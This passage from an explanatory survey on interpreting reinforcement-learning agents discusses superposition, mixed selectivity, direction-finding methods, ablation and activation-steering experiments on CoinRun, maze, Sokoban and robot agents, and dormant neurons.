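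The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so larger layers have room for far more features. But a direction is useful only if later layers can read the feature back. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, if a single linear map is to read back every combination of active features, the number of neurons must grow nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. Doubling the number of simultaneously active features therefore takes roughly, but not quite, four times as many neurons.

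It is uncertain how far this applies to a game-playing agent. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks. CoinRun has few kinds of object, so a memory layer with a few hundred neurons might have room for every feature the agent needs. But features that combine an object with its position and the character's movement would fill that room faster.

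Neurons can mix features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For example, two features with the perpendicular directions $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$ don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. In the toy networks, nothing favours one rotation over another, because no activation function acts on the compressed numbers individually. When a layer applies a function such as tanh to each neuron separately, training somewhat favours features that line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and normally reserve the word "neuron" for layers that have one. A recurrent layer such as an LSTM also applies its functions to each neuron separately, so its neurons could be specialised, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

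### Mixed selectivity in brains and recurrent networks

The CoinRun team took the term "mixed selectivity" from neuroscience. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Single neurons responded to varied and apparently disordered mixtures of task features, but the population still carried information about every task-relevant feature. The researchers could decode a feature from the population even after they removed single neurons' selectivity to it.

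The neuron imagined earlier shows how this can happen. It is active for a buzzsaw when the character is on the ground and for a coin when the character is in the air. Let $s$ be 1 for a buzzsaw and 0 for a coin, and let $g$ be 1 on the ground and 0 in the air. The neuron outputs 1 when $s = g$ and 0 otherwise. If the character is in the air half the time, the neuron's average output is 0.5 for both objects, so the average can't be used to tell them apart. But if a second neuron outputs $g$, the two outputs together always identify the object.

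Such mixtures can be useful to a network. No weighted sum of $s$ and $g$ can reproduce this neuron's output, because any such sum gives the same total for the two cases where $s = g$ as for the two where they differ. If the layer also has a neuron that computes the product $sg$, a later neuron can do it in one step:

$$1 - s - g + 2sg.$$

Rigotti and colleagues argue that neurons that respond to nonlinear mixtures of variables greatly extend the range of functions that later neurons can compute. In their recordings, it took many independent directions to describe the population's responses, and this number fell sharply on trials where the monkeys made errors. They recommend that researchers focus less on neurons with easily interpretable responses and more on those with mixed responses.

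Later recordings weaken the case somewhat. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas, so the amount may vary a lot with the task and brain region.

An artificial network provides a closer comparison to the CoinRun agent's memory. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a recurrent network trained on a task in which a cue determined whether colour or motion mattered. About 21.6% of its units were selective for both the cue and the sensory stimuli, which is the kind of mixture the CoinRun team suspected. Another 11.6% responded to both cues, 11.3% to both colours and 21.8% to both directions of motion. The colour and motion groups are weaker evidence for mixing, since a unit that responds to both red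 and green may simply respond to colour.

### From neurons to directions in the CoinRun agent

*Saliency as causality* reports using principal component analysis (PCA) to choose the directions whose rollouts the team found more meaningful than those of single neurons. PCA finds the direction along which the recorded hidden states vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

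However, the draft is inconsistent about the method. It names PCA but then describes rollouts that maximise activity along "the ICs", the usual abbreviation for independent components. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. The team may have used both methods, since researchers often run PCA before ICA to reduce the number of dimensions.

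PCA can blend features that independent component analysis (ICA) can separate. Suppose two independent features have equal variance and their directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, partly overlap. The principal components are then proportional to $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_2$, so neither matches a feature. If $d_1$ represented buzzsaws and $d_2$ chasms, maximising the first component would favour rollouts with both. ICA could recover the original directions, provided the features' values don't follow a Gaussian distribution.

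The team also measured whether a direction influenced an action. They computed the gradient of an action's score with respect to the hidden state and compared it with the direction. If $\ell_{\text{jump}}$ is the score for jumping, the quantity

$$d \cdot \nabla_h\,\ell_{\text{jump}}$$

gives the rate at which that score rises as the hidden state moves along $d$. In one set of rollouts, the agent jumped over a buzzsaw at timestep 20, and the team reports that the buzzsaw direction contributed to the jump. This links the direction to behaviour as well as to what is on the screen, although a gradient describes only small changes.

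### Swapping a buzzsaw for a box

For a stronger test, the team changed the agent's memory during simulated play. A CoinRun character can land safely on a box but dies on a buzzsaw. Whenever the agent's network moved its hidden state in the buzzsaw direction, the team moved it in the box direction instead. One way to write this is

$$h_t' = h_t - p\,d_{\text{saw}} + p\,d_{\text{box}}, \qquad p = d_{\text{saw}} \cdot (h_t - h_{t-1}),$$

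applied when $p$ is positive. For example, if a buzzsaw appears and moves the memory by 0.4 along its direction, the swap removes that movement and adds 0.4 along the box direction. The simulator still shows a buzzsaw.

The team reports, without statistics, that the agent jumped onto buzzsaws more often after the swap. One would expect this if the two directions carried the meanings the team gave them, but a damaged agent might also hit buzzsaws more often because it plays worse. The bar chart the team planned would have shown deaths by buzzsaw and landings on boxes with and without the swap. It would have been useful to also test a swap into a random direction of the same size. If that caused as many deaths, the box direction would have no special role.

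In a second swap, they replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island with the direction for a plain chasm. The agent fell into chasms more often, which they explain by saying that the agent expected to land on an island. That explanation fits the opposite replacement better, since an agent whose memory registers only a plain chasm should not expect an island. The draft may have the two directions the wrong way round. Without the figures or the code, this result adds little to the buzzsaw swap.

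### Removing a direction from a convolutional agent

The best quantitative evidence for directions in CoinRun comes from the study of the convolutional agent mentioned earlier. This agent has no memory and chooses each action from a single frame. The researchers focused on the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, because interpretable features were much harder to find in the others.

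They ran the agent on a few thousand observations and arranged the layer's activations in a table $A$, with a row for each position in each observation and a column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as

$$A \approx UV,$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain no negative numbers. Each row of $V$ is a direction, and $U$ records how strongly each direction is present at each position. Because the method can only add directions together, it tends to split activity into parts such as the edge of a platform or a coin.

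The researchers found more useful directions by applying the method to attributions instead of activations. An attribution is an estimate of how much an activation contributed to the agent's value output. Using attributions favours directions that affect the agent's estimate of success over those along which activations merely vary a lot. The results included directions for buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

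They then edited the agent's weights to remove one direction at a time. If $v$ is the direction, multiplying the layer's activations by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\|v\|^2}$$

removes the part that lies along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The researchers built this multiplication into the weights of the next layer, so the edited agent could play the real game. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure.

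| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common, while other failures barely changed. A generally damaged agent would have failed in other ways too, so this result rules out general damage, which remains a possible explanation for the memory swap. The edit for left-moving enemies was slightly less precise, since failures from right-moving enemies also rose. Enemies can change direction, which may account for some of these failures.

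The precision of the edits also suggests that superposition was limited in this layer, at least among the features that prevent deaths. In the example with three features and two neurons, removing the buzzsaw's direction would leave the coin and the enemy at opposite ends of one line. The layer's activations would then be the same for a screen with both as for an empty one.

The edited agent could still often detect buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points, while removing the direction raised it by 12.39, about 39% as much. The researchers tried repeating the edit but could not get beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the agent had other ways to detect buzzsaws. So even a well-chosen direction with a clear effect may be only one of several representations of the same object. A search for inputs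 that maximise it could produce a convincing buzzsaw without revealing the others.

Citing this study against single neurons is complicated because the directions were close to one-hot, meaning that almost all the weight was on one channel. Removing a direction was therefore roughly the same as deleting a channel. Since all the neurons in a channel share the same weights, the result is stronger evidence for the value of choosing the right channel than for features being spread across many channels.

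### Sparse autoencoders trained on agents

Matrix factorisation gave the researchers only a few directions, whereas sparse autoencoders can learn thousands. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail* (2026), researchers apply one to a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot using images and written instructions. They train it on activations from 500 rollouts and give it 2,048 features. For each activation vector $h$, the encoder computes

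$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

keeps the 64 largest values, sets the rest to zero, and reconstructs $h$ from what remains. At most about 3% of the features can be active at once, which encourages each to represent something specific. The researchers' aim is to see whether individual features reveal patterns of behaviour associated with success or failure. They give superposition as a reason for not interpreting individual dimensions.

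*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version for agents that play the Game of Hidden Rules. Here the autoencoder must also predict the agent's action scores, $\ell$, from its sparse code $z$. Its loss is

$$\|D(z) - h\|^2 + \beta\|z\|_1 + \alpha\|G(z) - \ell\|^2,$$

where $D$ reconstructs the activations, $G$ predicts the action scores and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The middle term keeps most of the code near zero. The last term pushes the autoencoder to keep information that affects the agent's choices, so something the agent tracks but doesn't currently act on may get less space.

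To use such a feature in activation maximisation, one would replace $h_i$ with $z_k$ as the target and leave the rest of the search unchanged. *ContextBench* did this for language models. But these features may not be clear, since the autoencoders trained on the maze agent learned the same shared encoding as the agent's channels.

### How much directions depend on the analyst

A layer has a fixed set of neurons but infinitely many directions, so an analyst has to choose a method for finding directions, how many to look for and what data to use. Each choice can change the result. If the chosen directions give clearer pictures than single neurons, that may be partly because the analyst could keep looking until something made sense.

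Koch and colleagues used levels with misplaced coins both to select the most important directions and to measure how those directions affected the value output. A coin direction might have had too little influence on those levels to be selected, even if it remained in the network. Selecting the directions on ordinary levels first would have avoided this problem.

Labelling the directions also involves judgement. In the convolutional CoinRun agent, the strongest examples for one direction all contained buzzsaws, but the direction was often active for platforms with no buzzsaw. The direction that responded to coins also responded to the white square that indicates full speed to the right. Coins never appear in the left half of the frame, where that square is, so the agent could use the same channel for both without confusing them. Directions can therefore have mixed selectivity too, and an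 optimised sample for a direction may need as much checking as one for a neuron.

Two researchers rated how interpretable these agents' features were, and they sometimes disagreed widely. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. For an agent trained on 100,000 levels, the figures were 91.25% and 70%. Both found features clearer after more varied training, but their disagreement makes the CoinRun team's informal comparison between neurons and directions harder to rely on.

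A fairer comparison would extend the blind test suggested earlier to rollouts for single neurons, PCA directions and random directions, without telling viewers which was which. If random directions did as well as PCA directions, there would be nothing special about the PCA directions. If neurons did worse than both, the case against interpreting them individually would be much stronger.

Targeting groups of neurons instead of single ones doesn't always improve the search. For the convolutional agent, optimising pixels for hidden channels past the first layer produced clouds of colour, and targeting combinations of channels made no noticeable difference. The combinations may have been too similar to single channels to be a strong test, but the result suggests that the search method was also a problem.

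### Evidence for single neurons

Some recent work on language models finds that neurons are an adequate unit of analysis after all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B on a task of choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They estimated how much each neuron or feature contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb. They then kept the largest contributors, set the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the preference remained.

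About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it, and they did about as well as an equally small set of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they measured each layer's output after a matrix had mixed its neurons together. Using the activations before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' point that interpreting individual dimensions makes sense only in a privileged basis.

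Arora and colleagues also examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron's description linked it to state capitals. Rescaling its activation changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions. They argue that neurons also have practical advantages over autoencoders, which reconstruct activations imperfectly, may split one concept across several features, and take extra computation to train.

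Their results don't show that each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron could matter for verb agreement in one sentence and for something unrelated in another, and a test on a single task would not reveal this. For the Dallas question, the analysts found 257 neurons with high scores and selected by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

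The evidence from agents is also mixed. In Wichers's apple-collecting game, one activation did nearly as well as the whole layer for the human's mood, so moving from a neuron to a group would gain little. A group may help more in the CoinRun memory, which has to combine what the agent sees with what happened before. The CoinRun memory also has much less room for specialised neurons than Llama, which has over 14,000 neurons in each of the layers that Arora and colleagues studied.

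Training can also make neurons easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits recovered from these models often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, but making the weights sparser reduced the models' capability. Optimising inputs for single neurons might give clearer results in an agent trained this way, but the agent might also play less well.

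## The view that only direct changes to a neuron show its role

Optimised inputs and recorded frames show what activates a neuron or a direction. On this view, only an intervention can measure how the neuron then affects the agent's behaviour.

Dai and colleagues optimised an image to activate a first-layer filter in one of their robot-arm agents. The image came out almost black, as if the filter responded to nothing. But when they set the filter's output to zero, the agent's success rate fell from 81% to 72%. They concluded that activation maximisation is not a proper way to judge how important a filter is.

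The chain rule shows why the two facts can come apart. Let $\ell$ be the score of an action, and let $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ be the neurons of a layer that every path from the input $x$ to the score passes through. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x}.$$

Activation maximisation follows the gradient $\partial h_i/\partial x$, which depends on the weights before the neuron. Directly changing the neuron's value by a small amount measures $\partial \ell/\partial h_i$, which depends on the weights after it. The clarity of a neuron's preferred input therefore doesn't show how large its outgoing weights are, and they can be close to zero even when that input is very clear.

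A search that returns a black image may have succeeded. For example, a filter that outputs $\max(0, 1 - b)$, where $b$ is the brightness of a patch between 0 and 1, has its highest output on black. Such a filter could help an agent find a dark object on a bright table.

The drop itself is less certain than it looks. For this type of arm, the researchers tested each ablation on 125 target positions, so a drop of nine percentage points is about 11 extra misses. They tested with both standard and noisy images. Agents trained in the same way averaged 99% on standard images, so the 81% probably comes from the noisy test, where some misses are due to chance. For two independent runs of 125 attempts, the standard error of the difference would be about five points. The researchers also ablated many filters, which made it more likely that at least one would show a large drop by chance.

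In their wider results, the effect of an ablation depended heavily on the task. Removing single filters barely affected the Fetch arm, which reaches for targets on a flat table. It had varied effects on the Jaco arm, which reaches for targets in three dimensions, and a few first-layer filters mattered far more than the rest.

### Ablating blocks of a control network

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, removed much larger parts of a network. They trained agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. Each policy network had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. The researchers set blocks of neighbouring units to zero, from 5% to 90% of a layer at a time, and measured how much reward the agent still collected.

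The pole-balancing agent generally performed just as well when the researchers removed up to half of its first layer. In the second layer, removing even a small share of the units badly hurt the performance of both agents that had to control a cart, while the pendulum agent still worked with a third of the units removed. The researchers suggest that the first layer represents how to swing something up and the second how to control the cart.

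That conclusion is weakly supported, because the three networks learned separately and need not divide up the work in the same way. The ablated blocks are also more or less random groups of units, because in a fully connected layer unit 100 is no more related to unit 101 than to unit 350.

To study single units, Meyes and colleagues calculated how strongly each unit's activation correlated with the agent's actions during an episode. When they removed units 100 to 119 from the first layer of the agent that swings up a pole on a cart, the agent failed, and its remaining units correlated more strongly with its actions than before. The researchers took this as a sign that units with very distinct roles make control less robust, although the pendulum agent showed the opposite pattern.

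But the stronger correlations could result from the failure. An agent that has lost control may push the cart back and forth in a simple rhythm, and many units would then follow it. Removing units one at a time would have tested their individual roles, but the smallest block in the study contained 15 units.

### Policy Dissection

Instead of removing units, one can drive them by hand. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, did this with agents that drive cars and control walking robots. They took the idea from experiments on primates in which electrical stimulation of different parts of the motor cortex produced different movements. Their method has four steps:

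1. Run the trained agent for five episodes. At every timestep, record the value of each hidden unit and of each attribute of the movement, such as speed or yaw (the direction the body faces).
2. For each attribute, choose the unit whose activity matches it best in frequency.
3. Describe each desired behaviour as a combination of attributes. A backflip, for example, needs more height, pitch and knee force, so it uses three units.
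4. While the agent runs, overwrite the chosen units with fixed values and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

For the second step, the researchers cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 timesteps and computed the power at each frequency. If $S_z(d, \omega)$ is the power of unit $z$ at frequency $\omega$ in window $d$, and $S_s(d, \omega)$ is the same for attribute $s$, the mismatch between the two is

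$$D(z, s) = \sum_d \sum_\omega \big(S_z(d, \omega) - S_s(d, \omega)\big)^2.$$

They chose the unit with the lowest average mismatch. This comparison ignores small differences in timing. Suppose a robot's yaw swings from side to side every 32 timesteps, and a unit does the same but 8 timesteps earlier. The ordinary correlation between them is zero, because the unit peaks just as the yaw crosses its midpoint, but their frequencies are the same.

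The timing then determines whether to force the unit up or down. If $p$ is the average phase difference at the strongest frequency, the forced value is

$$v = c\left(1 - \frac{2|p|}{\pi}\right).$$

The bracket is 1 when the unit and the attribute rise together and −1 when one rises as the other falls. In the yaw example, $p$ is $\pi/2$ and the bracket is 0, so the formula gives no guidance. This may matter in practice, since a unit that controls how fast the yaw changes would be a quarter of a cycle ahead of the yaw. The researchers usually chose the strength $c$ by trying different values and watching the result.

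Li and colleagues tested the method on a driving agent trained in light traffic. They moved the agent to 20 new maps with about three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. A person who saw trouble ahead could press a key to activate the units for a behaviour.

| Who drives | Timesteps with human input | Collisions per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | none | 3.37 | 75% |
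| Agent, with a person taking the wheel when needed | 30.58 | 0.32 | 92% |
| Agent, with a person activating units | 2.55 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Person alone | 405.57 | 0.47 | 95% |

The amount of human input is small partly because only key presses are counted, and each press keeps the units active for a while. The person also decided when to intervene, and a person driving alone succeeded just as often. The figures therefore show that the units are convenient controls, but not what they do when the agent drives by itself.

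A four-legged robot that could not sense its surroundings gave a similar result. On ground full of obstacles, it covered a distance of 6.55 on its own and 16.94 when a person steered it through its hidden units. An agent with vision, trained for those obstacles, covered 18.64.

The most direct test replaced human judgement with a feedback controller. It used another four-legged robot, which normally turned in response to a command in its input. The researchers set that command to zero and let the controller choose the yaw unit's value from the error in the robot's heading. The robot followed the target heading about as precisely as it did with ordinary commands, which is good evidence that the yaw unit can control the robot's heading.

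Frequency matching alone would have been much weaker evidence. In a walking robot, joint movements, body sway and the activity of many hidden units may all repeat once per step, so several units could match the same attribute. Forcing randomly chosen units by the same amount would show how much the matching contributes.

Li and colleagues also report that, during training, the speed unit's mismatch fell quickly when the agent's success rate rose quickly. But they chose that unit because it matched speed well at the end of training, so some improvement was to be expected.

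They tested the method only on continuous control with numerical inputs, and list discrete actions and convolutional networks as future work. CoinRun has discrete actions and image inputs, so their results may not apply to it.

### One activation in a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) directly set single activations in an agent that plays a Procgen game from images. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained the agent to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes ignores it and heads for the top right.

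A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. The researchers moved the cheese, watched the grids, and found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. They then set a single activation in one of these, channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and took each square in turn as the target. If the shortest path to the target has $n$ moves $a_0, \ldots, a_{n-1}$ from squares $s_0, \ldots, s_{n-1}$, their score is

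$$P = \left(\prod_{k=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_k \mid s_k)\right)^{1/n},$$

a kind of average probability per correct move. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55. It rose to 0.695 when the researchers set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0. These scores can look higher than the control they represent. A mouse with a probability of 0.647 at every move would complete a ten-move path without any deviation only about 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive after some detours.

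Steering worked best for squares near the route from the mouse's starting point to the top-right corner, and less well for squares further away. The unmodified agent tends to follow this route, so the mouse was often already likely to reach the easiest targets. Still, editing seven of the channels together raised the score at every distance from the route. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

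*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that first described this work, offers perhaps the best argument for studying effects directly. Channels 42, 55 and 88 all have high values at the cheese. Forcing an activation in channel 88 had almost the same effect as in channel 55, but the influence of channel 42 seemed limited to certain parts of the maze. A search for inputs that activate these channels would probably return cheese for all three and would not reveal this difference.

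The agent with several targets plays another Procgen game, Heist, and tends to reuse the same channels when it switches between targets. It has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time.

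We can learn little about any one neuron from an edit to a whole layer. The researchers also changed the agent's behaviour with a more local edit. In a maze with four arms, they set the activations to zero in the parts of the grid that corresponded to three of the arms. The agent then always went to the fourth arm, although nothing blocked its way to the others.

### Channels that store a Sokoban plan

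The maze and Heist agents have no memory. Some of the most detailed interventions on a recurrent agent, which does have memory, come from the puzzle game Sokoban. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied an agent whose hidden state has 96 channels, each laid out as a map of the board. They labelled 59 of these path channels because their activations show where a box or the agent will move later. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

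Taufeeque and colleagues set only the channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current observation. This erases the stored information but keeps the activations closer to those in training than holding the channel at zero would. Holding it at zero would also remove information from the current observation.

Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

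The researchers also edited channels to change the agent's next action, and tested this on 10,000 moves. The edits succeeded 99.7% of the time in the channels that feed the next action to the output layers and 86.3% in the channels for box paths, but only 53.2% in the channels for the agent's own path. The agent-path channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where it was.

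Earlier work on this type of agent used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a feature from many activations at once. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that editing activations to change a probe's output also changed the direction the agent pushed boxes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues added directions learned by probes to the agent's activations. In their examples, the agent formed and followed a different plan.

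In the comparison by Taufeeque and colleagues, editing the labelled channels worked better than editing with probes, which succeeded 82.5% of the time for box movements and 20.7% for agent movements. This counts against the idea that one always has to search for directions in a memory layer. But the scores are for groups of channels, and the researchers could not find a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels.

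The same gentle form of ablation would suit the CoinRun agent's memory. Sharkey and colleagues swapped directions in that memory but report no intervention on a single neuron.

### Neurons in robot models

Vision-language-action models contain feed-forward layers like those of language models. The output of such a layer is a sum

$$\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the model's running state. Häon and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, overwrite a chosen set of neurons $A$ with one value $\alpha$ in two such models, π0 and OpenVLA. This shifts the layer's output by

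$$\sum_{i \in A} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\,w_i.$$

The push is therefore zero when the neurons are already at $\alpha$ and grows as their normal values move away from it. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces the fixed value with a controller that adjusts the neurons while the robot moves, so that steering interferes less with the task.

The researchers translate each $w_i$ into the words it most resembles, then select neurons whose words fit the desired kind of motion. This labels a neuron by what it adds to the network, without searching for its preferred input. The label is only a hypothesis about how the neuron affects a robot's movements, and forcing the neuron's activation is one way to test it.

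*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to study where these models process language. The researchers apply it to the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that produce actions, to find out how changes in an instruction's wording affect those parts. The study has less bearing on the role of any single neuron because it concerns where the models process language.

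### Forced values outside the reachable range

A neuron may never reach the forced value in real play. Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by hand, trying different strengths on a single maze. Researchers could also redirect the Heist agent by changing one position in one channel, but most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Such edits show how later layers respond to values they almost never receive, which may differ from how they use normal ones.

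Copying activations from real play avoids extreme values. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of their 11 cheese channels with those from a different maze, then checked the mouse's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. Across 200 mazes, that move changed in 40% when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, even at values that real mazes produce.

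Copying these 11 channels can still produce an unnatural combination of values. Other parts of the network also track the cheese, so the later layers can receive two conflicting locations for it at once, which would not normally happen in a maze with a single piece of cheese.

### When other neurons compensate

Ablating a neuron can leave a behaviour unchanged even if the neuron contributes to it. Suppose an agent jumps when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 0.5, and a buzzsaw raises both neurons to 1. Removing either neuron leaves a sum of 1, so the agent still jumps. Only removing both stops it from jumping. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

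Something similar may be happening in the maze agent. When the team set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse's pursuit of cheese weakened only slightly, but reliably. Ten other cheese channels were still intact, so a larger effect would have been surprising.

The agent can also use feedback from the environment to compensate for an ablation. If the ablation makes a robot arm drift to the left, the agent can see the drift in the next camera image and correct it. Its success rate might stay the same even though the neuron affects every movement. Comparing the agent's action probabilities on the same recorded observations, with and without the ablation, would show this effect.

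Some ablations improve performance. Meyes and colleagues suggest that certain units play competing roles, so removing one can help. Dai and colleagues saw improvements only when an agent was performing below its best in conditions it had not trained for, and they suspected overfitting. In both cases the unit influences behaviour, so researchers who check only for damage would misjudge it.

### When the agent doesn't use the unit that way

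Forcing a unit can produce behaviour that the agent never shows by itself. One of Li and colleagues' two-legged robots had learned only to move forward, and forcing a few of its units made it do a backflip. It would be wrong to call these backflip units. They may affect height, pitch and knee force during normal walking, but checking this would require changing them by the smaller amounts that occur in walking.

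The researchers who studied the Heist agent have a similar doubt about their own result. Adding a constant to a layer reliably changes the agent's target, but they can't be certain that the addition works through the pathway that normally selects the target.

An intervention may also work in only one direction. Mini and colleagues measured how the cheese changed a layer's activations at the start of a maze. Subtracting this change made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. One member of the team suggested that more evidence of cheese makes no difference to an agent that can already see it. Raising and lowering a single neuron's value are likewise separate tests, and a researcher who tries only one may wrongly conclude that the neuron has no influence.

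To find out whether a unit matters in ordinary play, researchers have to remove it or hold its activation fixed while the agent plays normally. The slight weakening after ablating channel 55 suggests that the channel helps the agent find cheese, but much less than the steering experiment alone might imply.

The result of any such test depends on the levels the researcher chooses. Removing the buzzsaw direction from the convolutional CoinRun agent sharply increased deaths from buzzsaws, but it would probably have changed very little on levels without buzzsaws. Someone who tested the direction only on those levels might have concluded that it did nothing. Choosing suitable levels requires some idea of what the neuron responds to, and an intervention on the neuron doesn't provide that.

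## What it means when a neuron cannot be driven or its samples make no sense

A search for inputs that show what a neuron responds to can fail in two ways. The neuron's value may barely move, however long the search runs, or it may rise as intended but produce a frame or rollout that makes no sense to a viewer. Either failure may come from the search or the generator, so neither shows by itself that the neuron is unimportant or meaningless.

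If the search doesn't change the neuron's value, the quickest check is to run the agent on recorded play and note the neuron's highest value. If the search ends at 0.2 but a recorded frame gives 0.7, the search missed a better input. If no recorded frame exceeds 0.2, the neuron may be unable to go higher, or the search may have missed an input that would raise it.

### Flat gradients and poor local optima

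Take a neuron with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5).$$

At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the pre-activation is −0.5, so the output and its gradient are zero and a gradient search that starts there does not move. The neuron is on only where $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by more than 0.5, which is one eighth of the square of possible inputs. Twenty random starts would all land outside that region about 7% of the time. If the search maximises the pre-activation instead, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ everywhere and every start leads to $(1, 0)$, where the output is 0.5.

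In a deep network this may not be enough, because the neurons that feed the target may also be off. Computing the gradient layer by layer, from the neuron back to the input, shows where it vanishes. A common workaround is to give each ReLU a small slope below zero, such as 0.01, only when computing gradients. This gives the search an approximate direction without changing the agent's activations.

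Memory neurons can have flat gradients for other reasons. The slope of tanh at output $h$ is $1 - h^2$, which is about 0.02 when $h = 0.99$. In an LSTM, a neuron's value is $o\tanh(c)$, where $c$ is the stored quantity and $o$ is a gate between 0 and 1. If $o$ is near 0, the value stays near 0 even when $c$ changes a lot. Running separate searches on $o$ and $c$ would show which is stuck.

A search can also stop at a poor local optimum. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht and colleagues report that this often happened when they started from random noise. Starting from the recorded frames that activate the neuron most is usually better, and a gradient-free search provides an independent check. The highest activation found is more likely to be the neuron's real limit if searches from very different starts all end near it. If the results vary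 widely, further searches may find a higher one.

### Neurons that never switch on

Some neurons are inactive on nearly everything the agent sees. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron in a layer of $H$ neurons the score

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_k \mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|},$$

which compares its average activation with the average for the layer. They call a neuron dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0, a neuron must output zero on every frame in the sample. With a threshold of 0.025, a neuron that averages 0.01 in a layer averaging 0.5 also counts, since its score is 0.02.

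In DQN agents that play Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training, and it also rose in agents that control simulated robots. In an image classifier with fixed labels the share fell, but it jumped whenever the researchers shuffled the labels. They concluded that the main cause is that targets change during reinforcement learning, because an agent learns partly from its own estimates. Neurons that became dormant tended to stay dormant, and removing them did not affect the agents' performance.

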